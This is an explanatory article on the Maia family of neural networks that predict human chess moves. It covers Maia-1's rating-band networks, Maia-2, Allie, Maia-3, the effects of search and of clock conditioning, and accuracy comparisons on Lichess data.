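# Maia Chess: neural networks that predict human moves

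## What is Maia, and why build a chess program that plays like a person?

Maia is a family of neural networks that predict which move a person will play in a chess position. An ordinary chess engine is a program that evaluates positions and looks for the move most likely to win. Maia's developers instead trained it on games between people to predict the move a player of a given strength would most probably choose, even if that move is a mistake. Maia can also play full games by always choosing its top prediction, and the project's website, Maia Chess, offers games against it at levels from beginner to master.

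Four researchers built the first version. According to the University of Toronto's *New chess AI bridges gap between human and artificial intelligence*, Ashton Anderson was then an assistant professor there, Reid McIlroy-Young a doctoral student there, Jon Kleinberg a professor at Cornell University, and Siddhartha Sen a principal researcher at Microsoft Research. Microsoft Research's *Project Maia* traces the work to a conversation between Sen and Anderson, who were both keen on chess. Engines had been too strong for human players since 2005, and they wondered whether people could get anything better from engines than defeats and unexplained advice.

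McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) posted *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* as a preprint in June 2020 and presented it that August at KDD, a data-mining conference. The paper described nine separate networks, each for players within a narrow range of strength. Three of them went onto the chess site Lichess as automated opponents. In 2024, a team of six that included the original four introduced Maia-2, a single network covering all levels. The Maia website for play and analysis had its first public test in October 2024, and the full version, running on Maia-2, followed in July 2025 (Maia Chess, 2025).

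*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, which is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. *Introducing Maia-3* (Anderson, 2026) announced its release as free, open-source software on 24 May 2026. Maia-3 is no longer the most accurate predictor of human moves. In November, a model that also takes timing into account, from *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026), beat it by 1.34 percentage points on a test set that included very fast games, which Maia-3 had not trained on.

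### Ratings and Lichess

A rating is a single number for a player's strength. It goes up after a win and down after a loss, and it moves further when the result is a surprise. In the Elo system, the ancestor of the one Lichess uses, a lead of *d* rating points gives the stronger player an expected score, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½, of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 64%, and a 200-point lead raises it to about 76%. With an 800-point lead, the gap between 1100 and 1900, the expected score is 99%.

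Lichess is a free chess site, run by a non-profit, that publishes its members' games. By 2020 it had hosted more than a billion games, and over a million new ones were being played each day. Each player has a separate rating for each speed of game. The speeds range from HyperBullet (30 seconds per player for the whole game) through Bullet (one minute), Blitz (three to eight minutes) and Rapid (eight to fifteen minutes) to the slower Classical. When the Maia team did its work, the mean rating was 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000. A player rated 1100 was therefore weak by the site's standards but usually not a novice.

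### How Stockfish and Leela choose a move

Stockfish, the reigning computer champion in early 2020, chooses a move by looking ahead. It examines the legal moves in a position, the replies to each, and so on to some depth, counted in plies (a ply is one move by one player). It scores the positions at the ends of these lines in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, then works back to the current position, assuming that each side will pick its best move. Because the full tree of moves is enormous, Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which skips lines that cannot affect the choice. For example, once it finds a reply that refutes a move, it skips the other replies to that move.

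Human experts wrote the scoring rules in the version of Stockfish that the Maia team tested. On 6 August 2020, two months after the Maia preprint, Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* announced a neural network to score positions. According to Stockfish's documentation, the developers removed the old rules entirely in August 2023. The 2020 results for Stockfish therefore come from a design that is no longer in use.

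Leela Chess Zero (Leela, or Lc0) is a volunteer-built, open-source engine that follows the design of AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017. Its neural network takes in a position and produces two outputs. The policy output is a probability for each legal move, and the value output is a forecast of the game's result. A tree search then uses both, in a loop that Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* breaks into three steps:

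1. Start at the current position and follow the highest-scoring move, then the highest-scoring reply, and so on until the search reaches a position it has not yet examined.
2. Run the network on that position to get its value and its move probabilities.
3. Carry the value back along the path, updating the average value and the visit count of every move on it.

After many rounds the engine plays the move with the most visits. The score that steers step 1 is

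Q + c · P · √N_total / (1 + N).

Here Q is the average value found so far behind a move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. P is the move's policy probability, N is the number of visits it has had, N_total is the number of visits to the position it starts from, and c is a constant. The second term raises the scores of moves with a high policy probability and few visits. Suppose c is 1 and a position has had 100 visits. A move with Q = 0.15, P = 0.5 and 60 visits scores about 0.23. Another with Q = 0.10, P = 0.1 and 4 visits scores 0.30, so the next visit goes to the second move even though the first has a higher average value so far.

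Leela's network learns from games the engine plays against itself, not from human games. Volunteers' computers download the latest network, play these games and upload them to Leela Chess Zero servers, which use them to train the next network. Over a training run, the networks improve from almost random play to a level far above any person's.

Maia uses Leela's code and network design but is trained on human games instead of self-play. It plays the top move from its policy output, without search. Leela's developers have since added a search-free mode to the engine, which they describe as useful for Maia networks.

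### Does a weaker engine play more like a person?

The obvious way to weaken Stockfish is to limit its search depth, which is how Lichess made the eight opponents in its "Play with the computer" feature. With Leela, it is to use a network from early in training. Both methods produce a series of opponents of increasing strength, one of which wins about as often as a given person does.

McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg, Sen and Anderson asked whether a chess engine weakened to a person's level also plays like that person. They used the name "attenuation problem" for the question of whether reducing a system's performance makes its behaviour more or less like people's. Many chess players felt that weakened engines were easier to beat but seemed no more human, and commentators had praised AlphaZero and Leela for a more human style. The team found no measurements to support either impression.

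The project aimed at more than better sparring partners. In some fields, people will keep working alongside programs that outperform them because the transition is slow, regulations require human oversight, or people enjoy the activity. A program that approaches problems very differently from people can be hard for them to learn from, and its advice can even be dangerous to follow. Another page of Microsoft Research's *Project Maia* gives the example of a novice who takes an engine's advanced suggestion and may not understand the resulting position. Anderson complained that existing engines list every departure from machine precision but "can't separate out what you should work on". To do that, a program would need some model of what people at the player's level usually do.

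Chess suited the question for three reasons. First, superhuman programs already existed, so a program's own weakness would not limit which players it could imitate. Second, people played more than a billion games online in 2019 alone, and for each move the sites store the position, the choice and the time the player took. Medicine and lending, two of the fields the team had in mind, have no comparable record of individual judgments. Third, chess players range from complete amateurs to world champions, and ratings measure how strong each one is.

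### The 2020 test

The task was to predict the move a person had played. An engine's move-matching accuracy is the share of positions in which it chose the same move as the person. No engine could be expected to score 100%, because most positions arise only once, so it cannot look up what people played there before. CSSLab (2020), Anderson's research group at Toronto, also pointed out that the same person may play different moves if they see a position twice.

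The team built nine test sets from games played in December 2019, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999. Each held 10,000 games in which both players belonged to the band. The researchers left out Bullet and HyperBullet games, where players often care more about the clock than about the quality of their moves. They also dropped every move by a player with less than 30 seconds left, and the first 10 plies of every game, since many players memorize openings. About 500,000 positions remained in each set. The tests therefore measure fairly considered play by middling to good amateurs and don't cover time scrambles, beginners or masters.

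The team wanted programs that captured levels of skill as well as predicting moves accurately. Players of different strength choose different moves, so no program that gives one answer per position can be right about all of them. In a family of programs that captured levels of skill, the one meant for 1300-rated players would predict their moves more accurately than those of weaker or stronger players, and the same would be true at every other level.

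Neither engine came close to this. The researchers ran Stockfish at every depth from 1 to 15, along with eight Leela networks from different stages of training. The table shows the highest accuracy that some of these reached, and which players' moves they were predicting when they reached it. Leela's version numbers are its project's internal ratings and can't be compared with Lichess ratings.

| Engine version | Highest accuracy | Rating band |
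|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 9 | 39.8% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 11 | 40.6% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela 1000 | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela 1600 | 31.4% | 1100 |
| Leela 2200 | 37.1% | 1100 |
| Leela 2700 | 40.2% | 1400 |
| Leela 3200 | 46.0% | 1900 |

Across all the bands, Stockfish matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. Every version did better the stronger the players were, including the version that looks only one ply ahead. Depth 15 matched 1900-rated players about 5 percentage points more often than 1100-rated ones. CSSLab described the weakened versions as "regular Stockfish chess with a lot of noise mixed in". Accuracy fell as the depth limit came down from 15 to 5, then rose again towards depth 1, but the strongest versions were the best predictors for almost every level of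 player, including fairly weak amateurs. A likely reason is that weak players also find many good moves, such as an obvious recapture, and a strong engine gets all of those right.

Leela's accuracy varied much more between versions. Its early networks play not far from randomly, and Microsoft Research's *The human side of AI for chess* reports that the weakest matched fewer than 20% of the moves made by 1900-rated players. The strongest reached 46%, more than any version of Stockfish, which gives some support to the commentators who found Leela more human. But each network's accuracy hardly changed with the rating of the players. Leela 2700 matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. Weaker networks were slightly better at predicting weak players, and stronger networks at predicting strong ones, but none was clearly most accurate at a particular rating.

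Two players can be equally strong and still play very differently, because a rating depends only on results. If each goes badly wrong in one position out of twenty and plays well in the rest, they might win equally often without ever making the same mistake. An engine with a limited search depth makes one specific kind of error, because it examines everything that matters within that depth and nothing past it. A person may leave a queen where the opponent can simply take it, which an engine would catch with even a very shallow search, and in the same game follow a forced sequence far beyond that search's limit.

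The team also found that an engine's strength does not determine which moves it chooses. Stockfish at depths 11, 13 and 15 differed considerably in strength but predicted human moves almost equally well. The strongest Stockfish and the strongest Leela, both far better than the amateurs in the test, picked the same move in only 47% of positions.

These baselines did not rule out the possibility that an 1100-rated player is in effect a good player who blunders at random. If that were true, there would be no 1100-rated way of playing for any program to learn. The project could not have worked, and the engines' failure to find such a style would not reflect a flaw in their design.

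## How does the original Maia predict human moves, and how well?

The first version of Maia, now called Maia-1, consists of nine networks, each trained on games from one rating band. It made it possible to test whether weak players are simply good players who blunder at random. If they were, the most common move in a position would be the good one at every level, and the nine networks should have predicted much the same moves.

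### Training on human games

For each band, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg assembled 12 million Lichess games between players in that band. They drew equal numbers from 2017, 2018 and 2019, used none from the test month, and again left out the fastest games and time scrambles. Leela needs no more than 12 million games to go from random moves to superhuman strength, so each network had plenty to learn from.

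Maia's input is the current board plus the previous 12 plies, or six moves by each player. Versions without this history were about 3 percentage points less accurate. The history probably helps because people follow plans and react to what the opponent has just done. It has little bearing on the best move, which depends only on the position, apart from the rules on castling, en passant and repetition.

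The network represents all this as a stack of 8-by-8 grids and passes it through six residual blocks, each containing two convolutional layers with 64 channels. A convolutional layer computes 64 new numbers for every square from the numbers on that square and its neighbours, so twelve layers are enough for information to cross the whole board. Each residual block adds its input back to its output, so it has to learn only an adjustment, which makes a deep network easier to train. The network is small by Leela's standards. The team also tried 24 blocks with 320 channels, which was slightly more accurate but required much more computation.

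Further layers turn the result into the two outputs that Maia inherited from Leela. The policy output has an entry for each of 73 ways of moving from each of the 64 squares, and the program considers only the legal ones. For each position in training, the penalty to be minimized is

−log p(m) + (z − v)².

Here m is the move the person played, p(m) is the probability the network gave it, v is the value output's forecast and z is the result of the game. The first term is the cross-entropy, which is 0.69 if the network gave the human move a probability of 50% and 2.30 if it gave 10%. The second term is the squared error of the forecast, and the two have equal weight. The first term does not depend on whether the move was good. Its average over many positions is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the shares of players who choose each move.

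Training took 400,000 steps of 1,024 positions each, or about 410 million positions. The team used about one move in 32 on each pass through a game and shuffled the positions in a buffer of 250,000, so a batch rarely contained several positions from the same game.

A finished Maia network is a file of weights, which cannot play on its own but can be loaded into lc0, Leela's own program. In their code repository, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tell users to set lc0's search limit to one node. A node is a position that the search has evaluated with the network. With a limit of one, lc0 evaluates the current position and stops, so the policy output alone decides the move. A network used this way always plays the same move after the same sequence of moves, so the team added opening books to its Lichess bots to vary their play.

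### Accuracy at each level

The test was the one that Stockfish and Leela had failed. The table shows where five of the nine networks were most accurate.

| Network | Band it predicted best | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia 1300 | 1400 | 51.8% |
| Maia 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia 1700 | 1800 | 52.7% |
| Maia 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

Each network was most accurate at or near its own rating band, usually one band above, and its accuracy fell on both sides of that peak. The lowest accuracy in the range, 46% for Maia 1900 predicting 1100-rated players, equalled the best result of any Stockfish or Leela version at any level. Maia's lead over Leela was about the same in positions with one obvious move as in positions with several reasonable ones. Maia became less accurate on players rated above 1900, whose games none of its networks had trained on, and the strongest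 engines began to catch up.

These results count against the idea that blunders are random. Maia 1100 matched more than 50% of 1100-rated players' moves, compared with 46% for Maia 1900, an advantage it would not have had if blunders were random. CSSLab concluded that there is an "1100-rated style", which surprised the team.

But the style accounts for a fairly small part of what players do. Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 chose the same move in 65% of positions, and networks two bands apart agreed in up to 79%. No Maia network agreed that often with any version of Leela or Stockfish. So most of what Maia-1 learned applies to amateurs across the whole range, and knowing a player's level adds a few points of accuracy.

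### Predicting blunders

When a person makes a terrible mistake, such as leaving a queen to be taken, Maia predicts the exact move more than 25% of the time. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues proposed using such predictions to sort a player's mistakes into predictable ones, which are worth studying, and random ones. In their example, the networks predict that players stop choosing a tempting but wrong pawn move at a rating of about 1500.

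The team also trained separate networks to predict whether a player is about to blunder. They defined a blunder as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. They estimated that chance before and after each move by taking Stockfish's score and looking up how often players with such scores had gone on to win. Only about 10% of Lichess games come with Stockfish's analysis, but those games provided 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves for training. The test set contained 9 million of each, so random guessing would be right half the time.

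| Method | Board only | With player and game data |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 56.4% | 63.0% |
| Simple neural network | 62.9% | 66.0% |
| Residual network like Maia's | 67.7% | 71.7% |

The additional data included both players' ratings, the share of time left on each clock and Stockfish's score for the position, so the 71.7% accuracy depends partly on an engine's evaluation. A warning would be less reliable than that in a real game, where blunders are much less common than in the test. If one move in ten were a blunder, and the network were right 71.7% of the time about both blunders and other moves, about 22% of its warnings would be followed by a blunder.

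In a second task, the network had to predict whether more than a tenth of players had blundered in a given position, using only positions that had come up more than ten times in the data. The best network was right 76.9% of the time on a balanced test set of about 119,000 positions. Nearly all of these came from the opening or the late endgame, because exact positions seldom recur in between. The team suggested that the task was easier because grouping many decisions reduces the noise in individual ones.

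### The ceiling on accuracy

That noise also limits how well any program can predict single moves. If 40% of players at some level find the only sound move in a position, and 10% make each of six different mistakes, the best possible prediction is the sound move, which will be right 40% of the time. Only information about the particular player or situation, such as who is moving or how much time is left, could improve on this, so more training games or a bigger network would not help.

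Over a whole test set, the highest possible accuracy is the average share of players who choose the most popular move in each position. Researchers can't calculate this limit directly from the data because most positions occur only once. Other researchers later got more accurate predictions from the same networks by adding search, so Maia-1 had not reached the limit. Still, 53% is a better result here than it would be in a task where every question has one right answer.

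Accuracy also doesn't measure how much probability a program gives its predicted move. In the invented position, a network that gave the sound move a probability of 40% and one that gave it 90% would both have an accuracy of 40%. Perplexity distinguishes them. It is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the moves people played, so lower is better. If each network divides the rest of its probability equally among the six mistakes, the first has a perplexity of 5.7 and the second about 12.

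### Why Maia 1100 beats 1100-rated players

Maia always plays the move it considers most likely. In a position where 40% of typical players find the sound move and the rest are split among less popular bad moves, Maia finds the sound move every time. A program that predicts average players perfectly can therefore play better than they do. Anderson and colleagues compared a game against Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, who "tend to average out their idiosyncratic mistakes". Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that most members share. If the other 60% had all chosen the same bad move, Maia would have played it too.

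Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) analyzed this effect mathematically in *Transcendence*. They considered a model that has learned exactly how often a group of players makes each move. If the model picks moves at random with those frequencies, its average result is the average of the players' results, so it can't exceed the best player's. If it always picks the most frequent move, it is in effect taking a majority vote, and it can beat every player in the group. They proved that this happens, for instance, when each player is reliable in some kinds of position and plays randomly in the others.

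Zhang and colleagues then trained transformers on Lichess games, capping the players' ratings at 1000, 1300 or 1500. When the models almost always chose their top move, those capped at 1000 and 1300 played at about 1500, well above the players they had learned from. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap. The researchers attribute this to less varied training data, since choosing the top move works like a vote among the players and corrects errors only when the players make different ones.

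Maia-1's Lichess ratings show a similar pattern. In mid-2024, the Maia 1100 bot was rated 1459 in Blitz and 1578 in Classical, hundreds of points above its label. The Maia 1900 bot was rated below its label, at about 1755 in Rapid in May 2024 and 1686 in Blitz in 2026. Bot ratings are a rough guide because people can choose which bots to play and repeat a line that has worked before. Still, the two bots' ratings differed by a few hundred points at most, compared with 800 between their labels.

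A chess blogger, jk_182, found the same compression when trying to grade mistakes by calling an error "1400-level" if the networks up to 1400 made it and the stronger ones avoided it. This failed because the networks usually all found the right move or all missed it. On 20,552 Lichess puzzles, *Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance* put Maia 1100 at a puzzle rating of 1411, Maia 1500 at 1434 and Maia 1900 at 1435, counting a puzzle as solved if the first move was right. Puzzles usually require calculating several moves ahead, which a network limited to one node doesn't do explicitly. Stronger players calculate more, so calculation may be much of what Maia 1900 lacks.

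### Does search make Maia less human?

The 2020 paper seemed to rule out search as the remedy. When the team gave Maia ten rounds of tree search to examine continuations, its accuracy dropped by 5 to 10 percentage points, and further rounds made no difference. They concluded that search, though essential to a strong engine, makes predictions of human moves less accurate.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, found that the outcome depends on how far the search may depart from the human prediction. They built on a result by Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, who showed that AlphaZero's search approximately solves an optimization problem. It looks for the move probabilities π that maximize

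Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(h ‖ π).

The first part is the average value of the moves chosen, where Q(a) is again the value the search has found for move a. The second part is a penalty for departing from h, the probabilities the network gave before searching. In Maia's case these are its predictions of human play. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

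KL(h ‖ π) = Σ h(a) · log(h(a) / π(a)).

It is zero when the two are identical, and it becomes very large if π gives almost no probability to a move that people often play. The weight λ sets how much human likeness counts relative to value. It is proportional to c, the constant in Leela's search formula, and shrinks as the search gets longer.

In a position with two plausible moves, A and B, Maia might predict that 55% of players will choose A, while the search rates B slightly better, by 0.1 on the value scale. With 50 rounds of search and c at 10, the penalty dominates and A remains the favourite at 53%. With c at 2, B overtakes it with 54%. But if Maia predicts that 80% of players will choose A, the same difference in value, with c still at 2, only lowers A to 73%, so A remains the prediction. Search with a suitable c therefore changes Maia's prediction mostly in positions where people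 are divided.

Jacob and colleagues ran 50 rounds of search on three of the original Maia networks, using both their policy and value outputs. The table gives the share of human moves each network predicted in its own rating band.

| Network | No search | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| Maia 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 50.1% |
| Maia 1900 | 53.2% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 52.4% |

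The margin of error is about 0.1 points, so the gain for Maia 1100 is barely detectable, but the 1.1-point gain for Maia 1900 is clear. Maia 1900's perplexity also improved, from 4.22 to 4.13. Jacob and colleagues attributed the earlier failure to search settings borrowed from a standard engine. In their own tests, all three networks also lost accuracy with c at 0.5, the setting that most easily lets the search override the prediction of the human move.

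Search made Maia much stronger too. With c at 2, Maia 1900 scored 88% over 1,000 games against the version without search, when both picked moves at random according to their probabilities. Jacob and colleagues did not test the version with search against people, but they argued that a well-tuned search would bring Maia 1900 closer to the strength of the players it imitates. They also adapted the method to Diplomacy, a seven-player board game. There it predicted human moves as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much.

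The benefit in chess also grew with the time players had. For Maia 1900, it rose from 0.8 points in three-minute games to 2.2 points in games with 15 minutes per player and 15 extra seconds per move, though the second figure comes from far fewer games. This would fit with people calculating more when they have more time. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) extended this idea with Allie, a program that searches longer in positions where a person would think longer. In online games against players rated from 1000 to 2600, Allie's skill differed from its opponents' by an average of 49 rating points.

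## How have later models improved, and what do they still miss?

The Maia team trained its nine original networks separately, so their predictions could be inconsistent. For the same position, the 1300 network might predict the right move, the 1400 network a terrible mistake and the 1500 network the right move again. Real players seldom improve that way, and a teaching tool could not use such predictions to identify what a player should learn next. The method also wasted data by leaving out games between players of different strength.

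### Maia-2: one network for every level

*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as input. It represents each 100-point rating band with an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training, and puts everyone above 2000 in one group.

A convolutional network like Maia-1's first turns the board into a set of 8-by-8 feature maps. The next layers use attention, the central operation of transformers, to set how much each map draws on each of the others. The weights are

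softmax(Q* · Kᵀ / √d), where Q* = Q + (e_player ⊕ e_opponent) · W.

Each feature map supplies a query (a row of Q) and a key (a row of K), both lists of d numbers. The more closely one map's query matches another's key, the more information passes from the second map to the first. Softmax scales the weights to add up to 1. The new term added to Q is the two players' embeddings, joined end to end and multiplied by a learned matrix W. The same board can therefore produce different weights for a 1200-rated player and an 1800-rated one. Tang and colleagues call this skill-aware attention, and removing it lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point.

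Maia-2 was trained on 169 million Rapid games, with games between unevenly matched players deliberately over-sampled. Its input is the current board without the preceding moves. This made training faster and lets the network handle puzzles and other positions with no game history.

On games from the month used in the 2020 test, Maia-2's move-prediction accuracy averaged 53.25% across three groups of players, against 51.39% for Maia 1500, the best single Maia-1 network. But anyone using Maia-1 would pick a network to suit the player. Using the most accurate of Maia 1100, 1500 and 1900 for each group raises the Maia-1 average to 52.4%, which cuts Maia-2's lead from 1.9 percentage points to 0.8.

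A version of Maia-2 trained only on the pool of games used for Maia-1 predicted human moves with an average accuracy of 52.74%, so Tang and colleagues credited 73% of the improvement over Maia-1 to the new design and 27% to extra data. Some of that 73% also comes from data, because Maia-2's single network could learn from games between players of different rating levels, which Maia-1's nine networks had to skip.

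On another test set, Maia-2's perplexity was 4.07, compared with 4.67 for Maia 1900, the best Maia-1 network on that set. This means that Maia-2 typically gave the human move a probability of about 25% (1/4.07), while Maia 1900 gave it about 21%.

The larger change was in the coherence of predictions across ratings. Tang and colleagues called a model's treatment of a position monotonic if the probability of the correct move rose at every step up the rating scale. Maia-1 treated 1% of positions this way and Maia-2 treated 27%. The test is strict, since one small dip anywhere disqualifies a position. It also measures only smoothness, and players may not progress so steadily in those positions. A looser test requires the top prediction to switch once from a wrong move to the best one and stay there. The share of positions that passed it rose from about 17% to 22%.

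Changing the player's rating changed Maia-2's top move in at most 22% of positions, and changing the opponent's rating changed it in at most 6%. Two of the original networks, Maia 1100 and Maia 1900, predicted different moves in 35% of positions. These figures come from different sets of positions, but they suggest that some of the differences between the original networks' predictions came from training the networks separately and had little to do with the players.

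Tang and colleagues also randomly assigned either Maia-1 or Maia-2 to people who challenged their Lichess bots. Players asked for a rematch 41.2% of the time after facing Maia-2 and 40.3% after facing Maia-1. Distinguishing such a small gap from chance would take roughly 23,000 games against each bot. The safest reading is the team's more modest one, that better predictions did not make the bot less engaging.

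### Allie: the game as a sequence of moves

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* describes Allie, which reads a game the way a language model reads text, as a sequence of units called tokens. The sequence starts with the players' ratings and the time limits, then lists every move so far, using a vocabulary of 1,968 possible moves. Allie never receives the board position, so it has to work out where the pieces are from the moves. Its developers started from the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, and trained it on 91 million Blitz games. Its top choice was legal in practically every position from human games, and in 96.6% of positions where the king was in check from randomly generated games.

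Allie learns one embedding for a rating of 500 and another for 3000, and blends them for a player rated k:

e(k) = γ · e_weak + (1 − γ) · e_strong, with γ = (3000 − k) / 2500.

The embedding for a 1500-rated player is a mix of 60% the embedding for weak play and 40% the embedding for strong play. Neighbouring ratings therefore get almost identical embeddings, and even a rating with few recorded games gets a usable one.

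Human players also decide how long to think and when to resign. Allie has an output for thinking time, and its vocabulary of moves includes resignation. Its predicted thinking times correlated with the real ones at 0.70 but tended to be too short. Allie resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the human player had resigned, and in 0.1% of those where the player had not.

### Maia-3: the board as 64 squares

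Monroe and colleagues went back to giving the network the board as input, with one token per square to suit a transformer. Each token in Maia-3 starts with 96 numbers that record which of the 12 kinds of piece, if any, stood on that square in the current position and in each of the previous seven, followed by embeddings of both players' ratings. Maia-3 blends these embeddings as Allie does, between anchors at ratings of 0 and 5000.

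A transformer has no built-in sense of where its tokens lie, so its designers have to supply one. In text, the distance between two words usually does the job. Distance is a poor guide on a chessboard, where a bishop can cross between opposite corners in one move, but only if there is a bishop and nothing stands in its way. Maia-3's Geometric Attention Bias adds a term B to the attention formula:

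softmax(Q · Kᵀ / √d + B).

B is a 64-by-64 grid with a number for every pair of squares. To compute it for each position, the network compresses the whole board into a short list of numbers and uses them to mix a set of learned 64-by-64 templates. In one of the researchers' examples, the network updates its token for a rook on c1. The ordinary attention scores are higher for important pieces, while B's values are higher for squares a rook's move away. Combined, they direct attention to a pinned knight on c5. In the smallest released version of Maia-3, this method reached 55.4% accuracy, compared with 54.7% for a standard method that gives each square a fixed label.

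Earlier moves matter more than Maia-2's designers assumed. The small model scored 54.0% with no history and 55.4% with seven past positions. Using 31 instead brought no further gain. History helped most with weak players, perhaps because their recent moves contain information about them that their rating does not. Monroe and colleagues wrongly list Maia-1 as another model without history. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that its input included the preceding moves.

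The next table gives results on one test set, which Allie's developers built from 884,049 positions in 2022 Blitz games. Parameters are the numbers a network learns in training. The figure for Maia-1 uses whichever of its nine networks was closest to the player's rating.

| Model | Accuracy | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-3, large | 57.1% | 79 million |
| Maia-3, medium | 56.6% | 23 million |
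| Allie with search | 55.9% | 355 million |
| Allie without search | 55.7% | 355 million |
| Maia-3, small | 55.4% | 5 million |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% | 175 billion |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 23 million |
| Maia-1 | 51.6% | 92 million in total |

Maia-2 is the same size as the medium Maia-3 but scores 4.6 points lower. Some of that gap is not due to the transformer, because Maia-2 was trained on Rapid games and gets no game history as input. Maia-2 also trails GPT-3.5, a general language model that OpenAI did not design to play chess.

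Maia-3's advantage over earlier models grows with the players' ratings. For very strong players, its accuracy was up to 5 points higher than that of the best previous search-free model. For weaker players, accuracy seems to level off at around 50%, and Monroe and colleagues suspect that this is close to the highest accuracy possible because these players choose moves inconsistently.

Using one token per square also makes Maia-3 easier to study. The team trained a second network to break part of Maia-3's internal activity into 8,192 simpler features, and could trace each feature to particular squares. Of the first 20 features in one layer, they found 18 with a recognizable chess meaning, such as an enemy rook giving check. They describe this work as preliminary.

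### Scores from different tests

Accuracy depends on which positions are in the test. The same Maia-2 model scored 53.25% on a test of slower games that gave three broad groups of players equal weight, and 52.0% on a test of Blitz games. *UniMaia* (2026) notes that researchers commonly remove openings and time scrambles, as the 2020 test did, so results from tests that keep them are not directly comparable.

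*Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) reports 55.23% move-prediction accuracy on Rapid games for a model with 15.3 million parameters that takes the clock and the last 20 moves as input. Maia-3's figure is higher, at 57.1%, but the two models were tested on different positions, so the figures don't show which is better.

### Can one design be both strong and human-like?

Monroe and colleagues used the same design, which they call Chessformer, to build a network for Leela called Leela-CF. They trained it on games that an earlier Leela network had played against itself using search. Then they ran it inside the Leela engine against an older convolutional network of about the same size, for 2,000 games at each of three time limits. Leela-CF came out 105 to 112 rating points ahead. For comparison, Stockfish gained about 46 points in the 14 months between versions 16 and 17.

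Leela had already used earlier Chessformer networks to win TCEC Cup 11, TCEC Swiss 6 and TCEC Swiss 7, three online tournaments that also included Stockfish. It beat Stockfish in the final of the 32-engine Cup.

These results support the claim that one design can help with both predicting human moves and playing well. Monroe and colleagues go further and conclude that human compatibility and performance "need not be opposing goals". But Maia-3 and Leela-CF each do only one of these tasks. They share a design but have different weights, because Maia-3 learned from people's games and Leela-CF from an engine's. The two goals still conflict when, for example, an 1100-rated player is about to leave a queen where the opponent can take it, since Maia-3 should predict the blunder and Leela-CF should avoid it.

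Playing well and predicting human moves are more similar goals for strong players, who calculate more. As with Maia 1900, search made Allie stronger and also improved its predictions for players rated 2300 and above.

### The missing clock

Maia-3 does not take a player's remaining time as an input, and its training data leaves out the rest of a game once a player first drops below 30 seconds. For *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu trained two 23-million-parameter networks based on Maia-3's design, only one of which received the time limits, both clocks and the players' recent thinking times. The extra information raised accuracy by 0.73 points overall, but by 2.45 points when the player had less than 5% of the starting time left.

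The clock had a clearer effect on the quality of the moves. In severe time trouble, people blundered 11.6% of the time, the network with the clock 11.4%, and the network without it 9.5%. Dziwniel and Lu then gave the network with the clock false data indicating plenty of time, and its blunder rate on the same boards fell to 9.0%. The extra blunders were therefore due to the clock, not the kind of position that arises late in a game. The network without a clock had learned an average of calm and hurried play, and it was also slightly too weak when there was plenty of time.

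The network without a clock also predicts thinking time less accurately. When people had under 5% of their time left, they took 1.2 seconds per move on average, but the network predicted 3.1. Thinking time also depends on the move, since a forced recapture takes less thought than a sacrifice. When Dziwniel and Lu based the prediction on the move as well as the position, the average error fell from 3.75 seconds to 2.33. The original Allie makes one prediction per position, and people who played it complained that it sometimes took a long time to move when only one move made sense.

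### The October 2026 comparison

Marcus (2026), in *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot*, compared Maia-3 with two newer models, Chessbook-1 and Allie 2.0. Chessbook-1 is Marcus's own model and plays the training games on the site Chessbook, so Marcus had an interest in the result. On the original Allie's code page, ippolito-cmu's *Allie the Chess Bot*, the developers recommend Allie 2.0 because it performs better and supports every speed of game.

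Marcus used 28,000 positions, 4,000 from each of seven rating bands ranging from 600 to above 2600. They came from Blitz games played in September 2026, after the training data for all three models ends, and Marcus filtered out time scrambles. The table's last column is Marcus's score, out of 100, for how well a model's playing strength matches the rating it is imitating.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Typical probability of the human move | Strength score |
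|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allie 2.0 | 5.6 billion | 57.5% | 27.9% | 48 |
| Maia-3 | 79 million | 57.3% | 27.6% | 56 |
| Chessbook-1 | 199 million | 57.3% | 27.3% | 81 |

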